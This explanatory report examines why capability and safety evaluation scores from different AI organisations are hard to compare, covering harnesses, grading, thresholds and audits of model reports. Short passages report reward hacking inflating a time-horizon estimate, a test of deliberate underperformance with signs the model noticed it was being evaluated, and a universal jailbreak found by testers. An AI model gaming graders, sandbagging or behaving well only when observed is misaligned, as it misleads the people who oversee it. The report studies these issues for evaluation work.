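# Comparable metrics for capability and safety evaluations reported by different organisations

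## What makes two evaluation results comparable

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system whose result is reported. Companies that develop large AI models run evaluations before a release and publish the results in a model report, which many call a system card. Government institutes also run evaluations, as do independent groups such as METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Some evaluations are capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when the tester tries hard to get good performance from it, for example in answering graduate-level science questions or repairing software. The rest are safety evaluations, which test how a system tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work when someone tries to bypass them.

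People often compare these results to choose a product or to judge whether a developer has been careful enough. The consistent evaluation practices that would make this safe are still developing. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from NIST, the United States standards agency, described them as "only beginning to emerge". *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a field so fragmented that its comparisons often seem to be between unlike things.

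If Laboratory A reports that its model scores 62% on a test, and Laboratory B reports that its own model scores 58% on a test of the same name, A's model may be better. But each score depends on a series of choices, and the two laboratories could have made any of them differently.

### From a model to a published claim

An evaluation starts with an ability or behaviour that somebody wants to know about, which measurement theorists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as "a theoretical quantity that cannot be directly measured", unlike a person's height. A test can be called a mathematics test if its scores correlate with scores on other mathematics tests, and less closely with scores on geography trivia. If every test correlates equally with every other, the mathematics test may only be measuring a general skill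 at benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions). Two laboratories can use the same word, such as "reasoning", for different constructs. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), therefore tells evaluators to write down a precise definition, and what it leaves out, before they run an evaluation. However, a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, cited in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), found that vague definitions were widespread.

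Comparable results also need the same set of tasks, which a shared benchmark name does not guarantee. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose laboratory A did the same and its model solved 296 of the 477, or 62%. On the full 500, the score would lie between 59.2% and 63.8%, depending on the 23 problems A did not run, and that range alone is wider than A's lead.

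The harness is the software around the model during the test, including the prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time and spending. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified shifts results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, which is closely tied to the harness and partly a matter of how much they spend. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. On a test like that, B's 58% might be lower than the model could reach with a larger budget.

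The rule for grading awkward cases can matter more than the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, had filters that stopped prompts on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Depending on the route of access, a weaker model answered such a prompt instead, or the user got a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how the testing company Vals AI scored the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when the weaker model's answers were included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are correct, but the first is for a product that includes a weaker backup model, while the second reflects what Fable 5 would answer by itself.

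Reward hacking raises a similar problem. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the task or the grader to get credit without doing the work. This can affect a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was roughly 13 hours, and that it fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disallowed the reward hacking.

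After grading, evaluators aggregate the marked attempts into one number. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, averaging over attempts gives it 0.20 of a point. Under pass@5, which gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds, the expected credit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, provided the attempts are independent. A rule that requires at least three successes in five gives about 0.06. If A used pass@5 and B used the average, B could well have the stronger model even if A reports the higher score. The International Network wants evaluators to pick the rule that fits the purpose, such as an average for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk, and to publish their choice.

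Readers interpret a score by comparing it with a baseline, which is the performance of humans or of an earlier model. In the coding for *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, 146 cases had a human baseline and 305 did not. Human baselines also depend on how they were measured. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, mentions whether the participants could look things up, how long they had, what incentive they had to do well and how expert they were. If one organisation reports that its model is "above expert level" and another reports "below expert level", the difference may be due more to the experts than to the models.

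The last link is the judgement against a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer says it will add safeguards. Some developers base the threshold on the performance of human experts, and others use simulated attacks or specialists' opinions with a safety margin. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found no rigorous justification for the quantitative thresholds in the first version of Anthropic's policy. Two organisations can also disagree about the same case. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers also saw non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A better unit of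 measurement would not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about what follows from the evidence.

### Three degrees of comparability

"Comparable" can mean three things, and they do different jobs.

The weakest form of comparability is comparable reporting, where both organisations disclose the same facts about how they got their numbers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks for the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a reporting template for chemical and biological tests, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a shared data format for run-time details. Reporting these facts lets readers find out that two scores, such as 62% and 58%, are not comparable, but it does not make them comparable.

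*Evaluation Cards* (2026) automates part of this checking. Its software looks for pairs of reports from different parties that cover the same model, benchmark and metric, and flags a pair if the scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. A's lead over B is four points on a 100-point scale, which is below that threshold, so two reports on the same model could differ by as much without being flagged.

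Comparable conditions are a stricter requirement. Both models must face the same tasks, grading and budget, in the same harness or in a small set of harnesses that the tester fixed beforehand. Identical conditions can still put one model at a disadvantage. For example, GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the harness condenses earlier context to save room, so a shared harness without that feature would understate its ability. The International Network takes the sensible position that grading should always be the same, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best.

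Results are most comparable when they share a common scale, on which a value means the same thing whichever test produced it. Percent correct is not such a scale, since 62% on an easy test may reflect less ability than 40% on a hard one. METR's time horizon is an attempt at one, because it expresses results in hours of human work. The scale still has to be maintained. When METR expanded its task collection and changed its testing software, it reran models on the new setup so that the effects of the setup would not be mistaken for changes in the models.

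Which of these a reader needs depends on the question.

- To rank models, comparable conditions are enough, and a common scale is a luxury. If each laboratory instead used the harness that suited its own model best, the ranking is one of whole systems, and OpenAI asks evaluators to label it so.
- To check one model against a threshold, comparable reporting will usually do, provided that the elicitation was strong. Nobody needs A and B to use the same harness in order to learn whether A's model has crossed A's line, and a standard harness that draws too little out of the model could give false comfort. There is an exception. Developers sometimes clear a new model because it scores below an older one that they already consider safe, and that argument is a ranking, with a ranking's requirements. An outsider who wants to equate A's "below the threshold" with B's also needs to know that the two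 thresholds match.
- To follow a trend over years, only a common scale will serve. Models reach the top of a test, the field moves on to a harder one, and the old percentages lead nowhere. Over the working life of a single test, unchanged conditions can stand in for it.

### A common framework is not a shared metric

A common analytical framework is an agreed set of categories, questions and thresholds that organisations use to report results. A metric is the quantity they report, with its unit and scoring rule. Organisations can adopt one without the other, although people who call for "common standards" often seem to want both.

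NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments that suit their own goals, but it does not define a metric. Two firms could follow it faithfully and still end up with different tests and no common unit. This is deliberate, because uses of AI vary so much. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) is also meant to help readers compare evaluations without imposing "rigid formats". When such frameworks work, they make reporting comparable.

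Results that use the same metric may still not be comparable. Everyone who uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, reports the share of correct answers. Yet Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* found that different implementations of the test gave widely different scores and even changed the ranking of the models. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, Epoch AI found that developers' scores match independent runs, even though popular testing libraries use different prompts and randomness settings. A simple test with 198 fixed questions apparently tolerates some variation in setup. The harness matters most on tests in which a model works through many steps with tools.

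Even if a score of 62% were perfectly standardised, readers would still need a framework that defines what the score is evidence for and what level is alarming. Too much uniformity also has drawbacks. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

### Why safety evaluations are harder to compare

Most of the agreed guidance covers capability, and there are good reasons why it covers safeguards and behavioural tendencies less. The International Network's guide excludes tests of both. OpenAI does cover safeguards, but says in a footnote that it does not try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate misaligned behaviour.

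Capability evaluations estimate the best performance a model can achieve, so if one organisation legitimately gets a higher score from a model than another did, the higher score is the better estimate. Evaluations of a model's tendencies have no such common standard. How often a model deceives its user depends on the user, the task and the available tools, so two laboratories that sample different situations can report different rates and both be right. A harness that lets a model work for longer may also bring out kinds of unwanted behaviour that a short test would never show.

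Evaluators also disagree about what to count as a failure. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic advises researchers who study the effects of AI on users to count both harm and needless refusal. If a model refuses a reasonable question from a distressed user, a laboratory that counts only harm will pass it, while one that follows Anthropic's advice will fail it on the same transcript.

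Comparability also depends on whether each model suspects it is being tested. Apollo, an independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform after learning that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples without that pressure. If A's model notices tests more often than B's does, the two are not tested under the same conditions even when the prompts are identical, and A's model may behave well partly because it is being observed.

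The results of safeguard tests also depend on the attacker's skill. In the UK institute's work on GPT-5.5, expert testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack pattern that gets past the safeguards across many prompts, and built a custom harness to reuse it at every turn. A less skilled team might have reported that the safeguards held. ISED Canada reasonably advises evaluators to withhold attack methods that could help malicious users, so the public cannot fully check how skilled a team was, and reports of these tests are only partly comparable.

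### What a reader must know about 62% and 58%

Before calling A's model better, a reader needs answers to these questions about both laboratories:

1. Which version of the test did they run, did they run every item, and could the model have seen the items in training?
2. What exactly did they test: which model version, at what reasoning setting, through which provider, with safeguards on or off, and with or without a substitute model?
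3. What harness, tools and budget did the model have, and was its score still rising when the budget ran out?
4. On which items did they tune their prompts? The International Network counts tuning on the same items that produce the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.
5. Who or what graded the answers, and how did the grader treat refusals, crashes and reward hacking?
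6. How many attempts did each task get, and by what rule did they combine them?
7. How many items were there? On 100 questions, by ISED Canada's reckoning, a score of 83% has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a lead of four points may be nothing but luck.
8. Who ran the test, and what did they stand to gain? Here each laboratory graded its own model.

If the answers agree and the gap is larger than chance would explain, A's model is better at this test, in this harness and at this budget. If only the harnesses differ, and each laboratory chose its own carefully, the reader can still say that A's system outscored B's, which may be more useful to someone buying the whole product.

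## What audits of developers' reports find

Readers can answer those eight questions only if the laboratories publish the details. Since 2025 several groups have checked whether they do, mostly by comparing model reports with a checklist of what a careful report would contain. One project uses software to check about 100,000 published scores. All the groups found large gaps, even among the companies that disclose the most.

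### How STREAM marks a report

The most thorough checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which researchers from GovAI (an AI governance institute), METR, Stanford and the biosecurity group SecureBio published in August 2025. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but not red-teaming, in which experts probe a model by hand, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task.

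Luca Righetti, one of the authors, had already written a checklist for reading companies' test reports. Three lead authors expanded it independently, merged their versions and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also tried a near-final version on two model reports, and the team clarified the wording after their feedback.

The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

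- Threat relevance: which capability the test measures and what kind of attacker it concerns, which scores would suggest that the capability is present or absent, and an example question.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there are and in what format, who or what marks the answers, and how well the markers agree.
- Elicitation: which model version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and budget the model had.
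- Performance: the average or best score, the uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: who the human participants were, how they scored and how much time they had, or why there were none.
- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, what it expects in the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

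A report earns half a point on a criterion for meeting the minimum requirement, and a full point if it also contains all or most of a longer list of items. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval with its level (such as 95%) or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Markers apply the first five groups of criteria to each test separately and the sixth once to the whole report. The authors do not think a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise it unless it fully satisfies all 28 criteria.

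Only what is in the model report counts. If a benchmark's original paper gives human experts' scores but the developer's report omits them, the developer gets no credit for a human baseline. This rule keeps the evidence in one place, but a low mark may reflect only where a company put its details. Developers don't lose credit for withholding information that would help an attacker, provided an independent body has seen it and vouches for it in the report.

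### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied version 1 of the STREAM standard, the latest version at the time, to OpenAI's model report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, so none was written to satisfy it. The auditors chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available.

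Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (a test either has a human baseline or lacks one), so they never all apply to the same test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and 8 of the 22 that applied to its long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's highest result was 5 of 19.

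Encouragingly, the three companies left out different things. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. A developer that matched the best report on each criterion would go from meeting about half of the criteria at least partly to meeting more than two-thirds.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about laboratory problems, but they reported their results inconsistently. Google DeepMind published labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Readers would have needed both from all three companies to compare the models with each other and with experts.

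Seven criteria went unmet in every report. Three of them matter most for comparison:

- No company gave an example question from its tests. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether those questions called for recalling facts or for planning, or how hard they were.
- No company described its elicitation in full. Readers therefore could not judge how close the scores came to the models' best performance.
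- No company specified what results would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI has indicative thresholds that it uses internally, but neither explained how the results would have had to combine to produce a different risk level.

Developers may have omitted some of these details for reasons such as security or commercial value. Those reasons hardly apply to the details that are easiest to add, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, which developers can copy from a benchmark's own paper.

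The three auditors had co-written the standard, and they concede that reasonable people could mark some items differently. For most tests, two of them marked separately before all three settled the disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object. Because time was short, only one of them marked Gemini 2.5 Pro before the group discussion. A difference of one or two criteria therefore means little, but the gap between Google DeepMind and the others is larger than that. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar view in its July 2025 review. In *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it rated the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's report "high" in detail and Google DeepMind's "moderate".

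### A well-documented test can still be a poor one

STREAM grades only how evaluations are reported, and it warns that a report can comply even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. OpenAI's results for o3 are close to an example of this.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, and disclosed that it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling, so it could no longer separate the two models. OpenAI concealed nothing, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. Even a perfect description of the easier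 format would not have revealed the nine-point gap, because finding it required running the harder test.

Adding a missing item can also mislead. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, which made the results look far more striking than in Google DeepMind's own chart. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But as the auditors note in a caption, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so the comparison on that test is biased in the model's favour.

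*Position* (2026), a paper about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, explicitly warns that missing documentation does not prove that nobody did the work. It reviewed the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Among those with a model or system card, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and such material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card, so outsiders could not compare any safeguards their makers may have had.

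### Companies that report less

The three reports of spring 2025 are among the best examples of reporting. The Future of Life Institute found much larger differences among the eight companies in its November 2025 edition. It checked what they had published on four subjects: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published something on all four. xAI covered three but did not tie its results to any risk level. Meta mentioned expert tests for weapons risk but did not describe how it ran them. The institute found no reported evaluations on any of the four subjects for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

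A common unit would not make results comparable for those last three models, because one side has published none.

The institute gave credit for details published outside the main report. Google DeepMind, for example, described the methods of its deception tests in a separate paper rather than in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Under a single-document rule like STREAM's, this would have counted as an omission, so two audits can agree on the facts and still give the same company different marks.

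Reed and colleagues thought that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, and they asked others to repeat the exercise on newer ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of the language-model reports of 2026. However, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards to learn how those companies approach practical problems, but that the cards rarely give enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Cotra, who has taken part in METR's incident investigations, applies the same standard to METR, noting that it published its methods for one such investigation but withheld the prompts and code.

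### What the software found in 100,000 scores

*Evaluation Cards* covers more results in less depth. It uses a program to collect public results and record which details are missing, rather than having three people debate one report. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

The program draws on three kinds of source. The shared database Every Eval Ever supplies scores and the settings behind them. The tool Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to write a description of each benchmark from its paper and online files. Public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as release dates. The program then has to work out which records belong together, because the same model may appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another.

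It also splits up overly broad benchmark names. A claim such as "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" becomes a path with five levels: the MATH family of tests, the collection in which the score appeared, the particular benchmark (MATH-500), the part of that benchmark the score covers, and the metric (accuracy). This helps readers avoid treating two "MATH" scores with different paths as directly comparable.

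For each record the program computes four signals:

- Reproducibility: whether the record contains the minimum settings needed to rerun the test. These are the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the maximum length of an answer, and for tests of agents also the harness, the plan and the limits.
- Completeness: the share of 28 fields that have an entry for a benchmark, from 0 to 1. These fields are not STREAM's criteria.
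- Provenance: whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and what known risks the benchmark carries.
- Comparability: the 5% check for diverging scores, with a list of the settings that differ.

The program shows readers these gaps but gives no grade. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum settings. Results from agent tests never included the plan or the limits. In 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both a developer and an outsider, the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, and the developers' had none.

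Median completeness was 10.7%, but this figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the program very likely had no description to read for the median benchmark. The project also invented at least one of the 28 fields, which stays empty until somebody volunteers an entry. The figures on settings can also overstate what is missing, because if a developer states the temperature in an appendix and the database does not pick it up, the program counts it as missing. The project therefore measures what a reader can find in a common format, which is less than what developers have disclosed.

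Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, which leaves roughly 900 pairs where a reader could check one party's account against another's. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these (51.9%) their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The share falls to 7.2% across all pairs with more than one reporter, presumably because many of those reports have no metric in common. Not every difference above the threshold is a real disagreement, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance, so two honest runs of a short test could easily exceed it.

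Half is still a large share, and these are the cases in which people were most likely to agree. Readers who see only one score for a model have no reason to think that score is more reliable.

A second report is less useful for checking a developer's claim if it measures something different. Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 lay roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. CAISI printed Z.ai's claims next to its own findings and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. The two comparisons could both be right, because one is about coding and the other is about overall capability.

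Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, a separate project despite the name, tried to fill in a one-page summary for each of three models from what the developers had published. For OLMo 2, they found one average safety score across six datasets, with no way to tell whether the model did badly on toxicity or on bias. The main problem with OLMo 2, an unusually open model, was that the details were scattered across several documents. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not determine which metric or prompting method was used to produce the benchmark scores. Alibaba advertised that it had trained Qwen3 on 119 languages but did not make clear how many it had tested the model in.

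### Do "High" and "ASL-3" mean the same thing?

Developers summarise dangerous-capability results as a level, and many readers will see only the level. Each company has its own set.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model has "High" capability if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and "Critical" capability if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". These levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

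In 2025, Anthropic used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, its biological tests for ASL-3 measured whether a model could help people with little expertise through the core steps of a biological attack, and those for ASL-4 measured whether it could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale biological research. Anthropic has since adopted the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, so anyone comparing its 2025 and 2026 results also has to match the old labels with the new ones.

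Many of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels concern either "uplift", the help a model gives people, or "autonomy", what it can do by itself. A level can have a lower alert threshold, which serves as an early warning.

The Future of Life Institute's survey of autumn 2025 allows a comparison of three models:

| Subject | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
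|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Treated as High for biology and chemistry | Tested against ASL-3 and ASL-4, biology only | Below the alert threshold for Uplift Level 1; tests also covered nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Capability tracked | No formal threshold at any ASL | Past the alert threshold for Uplift Level 1, but below the level itself |
| AI research | Capability tracked | Tested against two AI R&D thresholds and an earlier checkpoint | Below Uplift Level 1 and Autonomy Level 1 |

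The levels most likely to match are OpenAI's High and Anthropic's ASL-3 in biology. Both concern roughly the same risk, that existing dangers will come within reach of more people, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that both companies regard help to a malicious novice as high risk. Their thresholds may still differ. OpenAI's level also covers chemistry, which Anthropic did not test for this model, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework that defines High does not describe the tests behind it.

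At the next level up, the two companies' thresholds no longer match. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on whether the danger is new, whereas Anthropic's ASL-4 tests concerned how advanced the research is. A model that greatly sped up a state laboratory's work on a known pathogen would have the kind of capability the ASL-4 tests were meant to detect, but it would not necessarily create an "unprecedented" path to harm. A model that gave a small group a wholly new type of weapon would fit OpenAI's definition more clearly than Anthropic's.

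Google DeepMind's levels are no easier to match to other companies' levels. The table lists GPT-5 as High for biology and Gemini 2.5 Pro as below even the alert threshold. The labels alone cannot show whether GPT-5 was the more dangerous model or Google DeepMind drew its line higher. Both companies had used versions of the same virology test, and in the figures that Reed and colleagues assembled, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at or above expert level on most of its tests. Anthropic had no cyberattack threshold to compare with the other two companies' levels.

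Even if the definitions agreed, the same label could still require different measures, including within one company. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High in biology requires both security controls and safeguards against misuse when OpenAI releases the model, but High in AI self-improvement requires only security controls.

The standard of proof also affects when a developer applies a capability label. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described the evidence as preliminary. Given identical scores, a developer that acts once it cannot rule out a capability will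 apply a label sooner than one that waits for positive proof.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, and says there that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

An outsider can say that OpenAI's High and Anthropic's ASL-3 addressed a similar worry about novices and biology, but nothing published supports treating any two of the levels as equal. Cotra makes a related complaint that companies' claims about a different danger, the loss of human control over AI, are too general to verify or disprove. She would rather they published much more concrete evidence before anyone sets up a system of audits. The difficulty of comparing the threshold labels suggests that she is right about the order.

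### How much of its own research does a laboratory's AI do?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for models' ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make every other risk arrive sooner. All three publish figures that seem relevant to which laboratory is furthest along, but the figures measure different things.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its shared code base in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose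 from under 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI gives no share, but announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work.

Ranking these figures would be misleading, because the 80% and the 26% describe the same laboratory. If two companies had each published one of them, readers would have concluded that the company reporting 80% was three times as far along as the other.

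The share of code written by AI is an awkward metric even when both sides use it. If AI and people each do half of a laboratory's programming work, but the AI writes twice as many lines for the same amount of work, the AI's share of the code is two-thirds. If the company asks for more compact code, that share falls even though the research hasn't changed. A line count also doesn't distinguish a new training method from routine test files.

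The share that Claude "leads" is closer to what readers want to know, but it depends on where a rater draws the line between leading and assisting. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models as raters. OpenAI's milestone has a similar problem. The trade publication Help Net Security reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Another company could reasonably disagree with OpenAI about whether such a task counts as the intern's work or the supervisor's.

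No calculation can convert one of these figures into another. Ranking the companies would require them to let the same outside raters judge a random sample of each company's projects, using one definition of who led the work.

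## The same model tested under different conditions

A checklist can show which settings a developer left out, but measuring how much they matter requires retesting the same model with one condition changed. Several groups did this in 2026. Some changes moved the score by a point or two, while one raised it from 62.7% to 99.9%.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for one model on the same semi-private games in two harnesses.

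The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long, which engineers call compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
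|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort appears to matter enormously on this test in the Standard column but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter column. The best Provider Adapter run also scored better than the best Standard run and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

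OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness of the time limited what an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could remember. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, so it is unclear which one helped more.

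After Astra's launch, readers soon mixed up the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% even though only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### A standard harness or each model's best

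ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal, provider-neutral interface, which makes differences in scores easier to attribute to the models. Adapting the harness to each model makes this attribution somewhat harder. ARC Prize also thinks that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve these games while deciding for itself what to write down. It also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and search programs. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

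The argument for testing each model in its best harness is that this harness is the one people use. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a long task, and its own products keep it too. A score obtained without this memory predicts little about what a customer or an attacker could get the model to do.

OpenAI's argument also explains how an identical harness can favour some models. Discarding hidden reasoning would hurt OpenAI's models, which learned to rely on it, more than a model trained to put everything in visible notes. A shared harness can also favour OpenAI's models. For comparisons of coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness. Anyone can inspect it and hold it fixed, but OpenAI's models are presumably better suited to it than rival models are.

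The choice of harness may even determine whether there is a gap to report. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, less than half of Astra's score in the Standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. Astra is therefore either 32 points ahead or level, depending on the harness. The 99.95% is a vendor's own result, and Strands may have used different games from those behind the leaderboard score. Even if the result holds up, the two models are level only at the test's ceiling, which could hide a difference in ability.

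ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them. This seems right, since the Standard column is better for ranking models, while the best harness anyone can build is the relevant one for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Even that harness may not reveal the model's limit. When performance is still rising with the budget, OpenAI wants evaluators to call the score a lower bound. It also asks them to consider the expected cost of each success, because a model that succeeds one time in fifty is still a threat if fifty attempts are cheap.

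### Memory limits and internet access

Two organisations can run the same harness on different computers and get different scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a mismatch between Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster.

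Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, ranging from a limit at the recommended amount to no limit.

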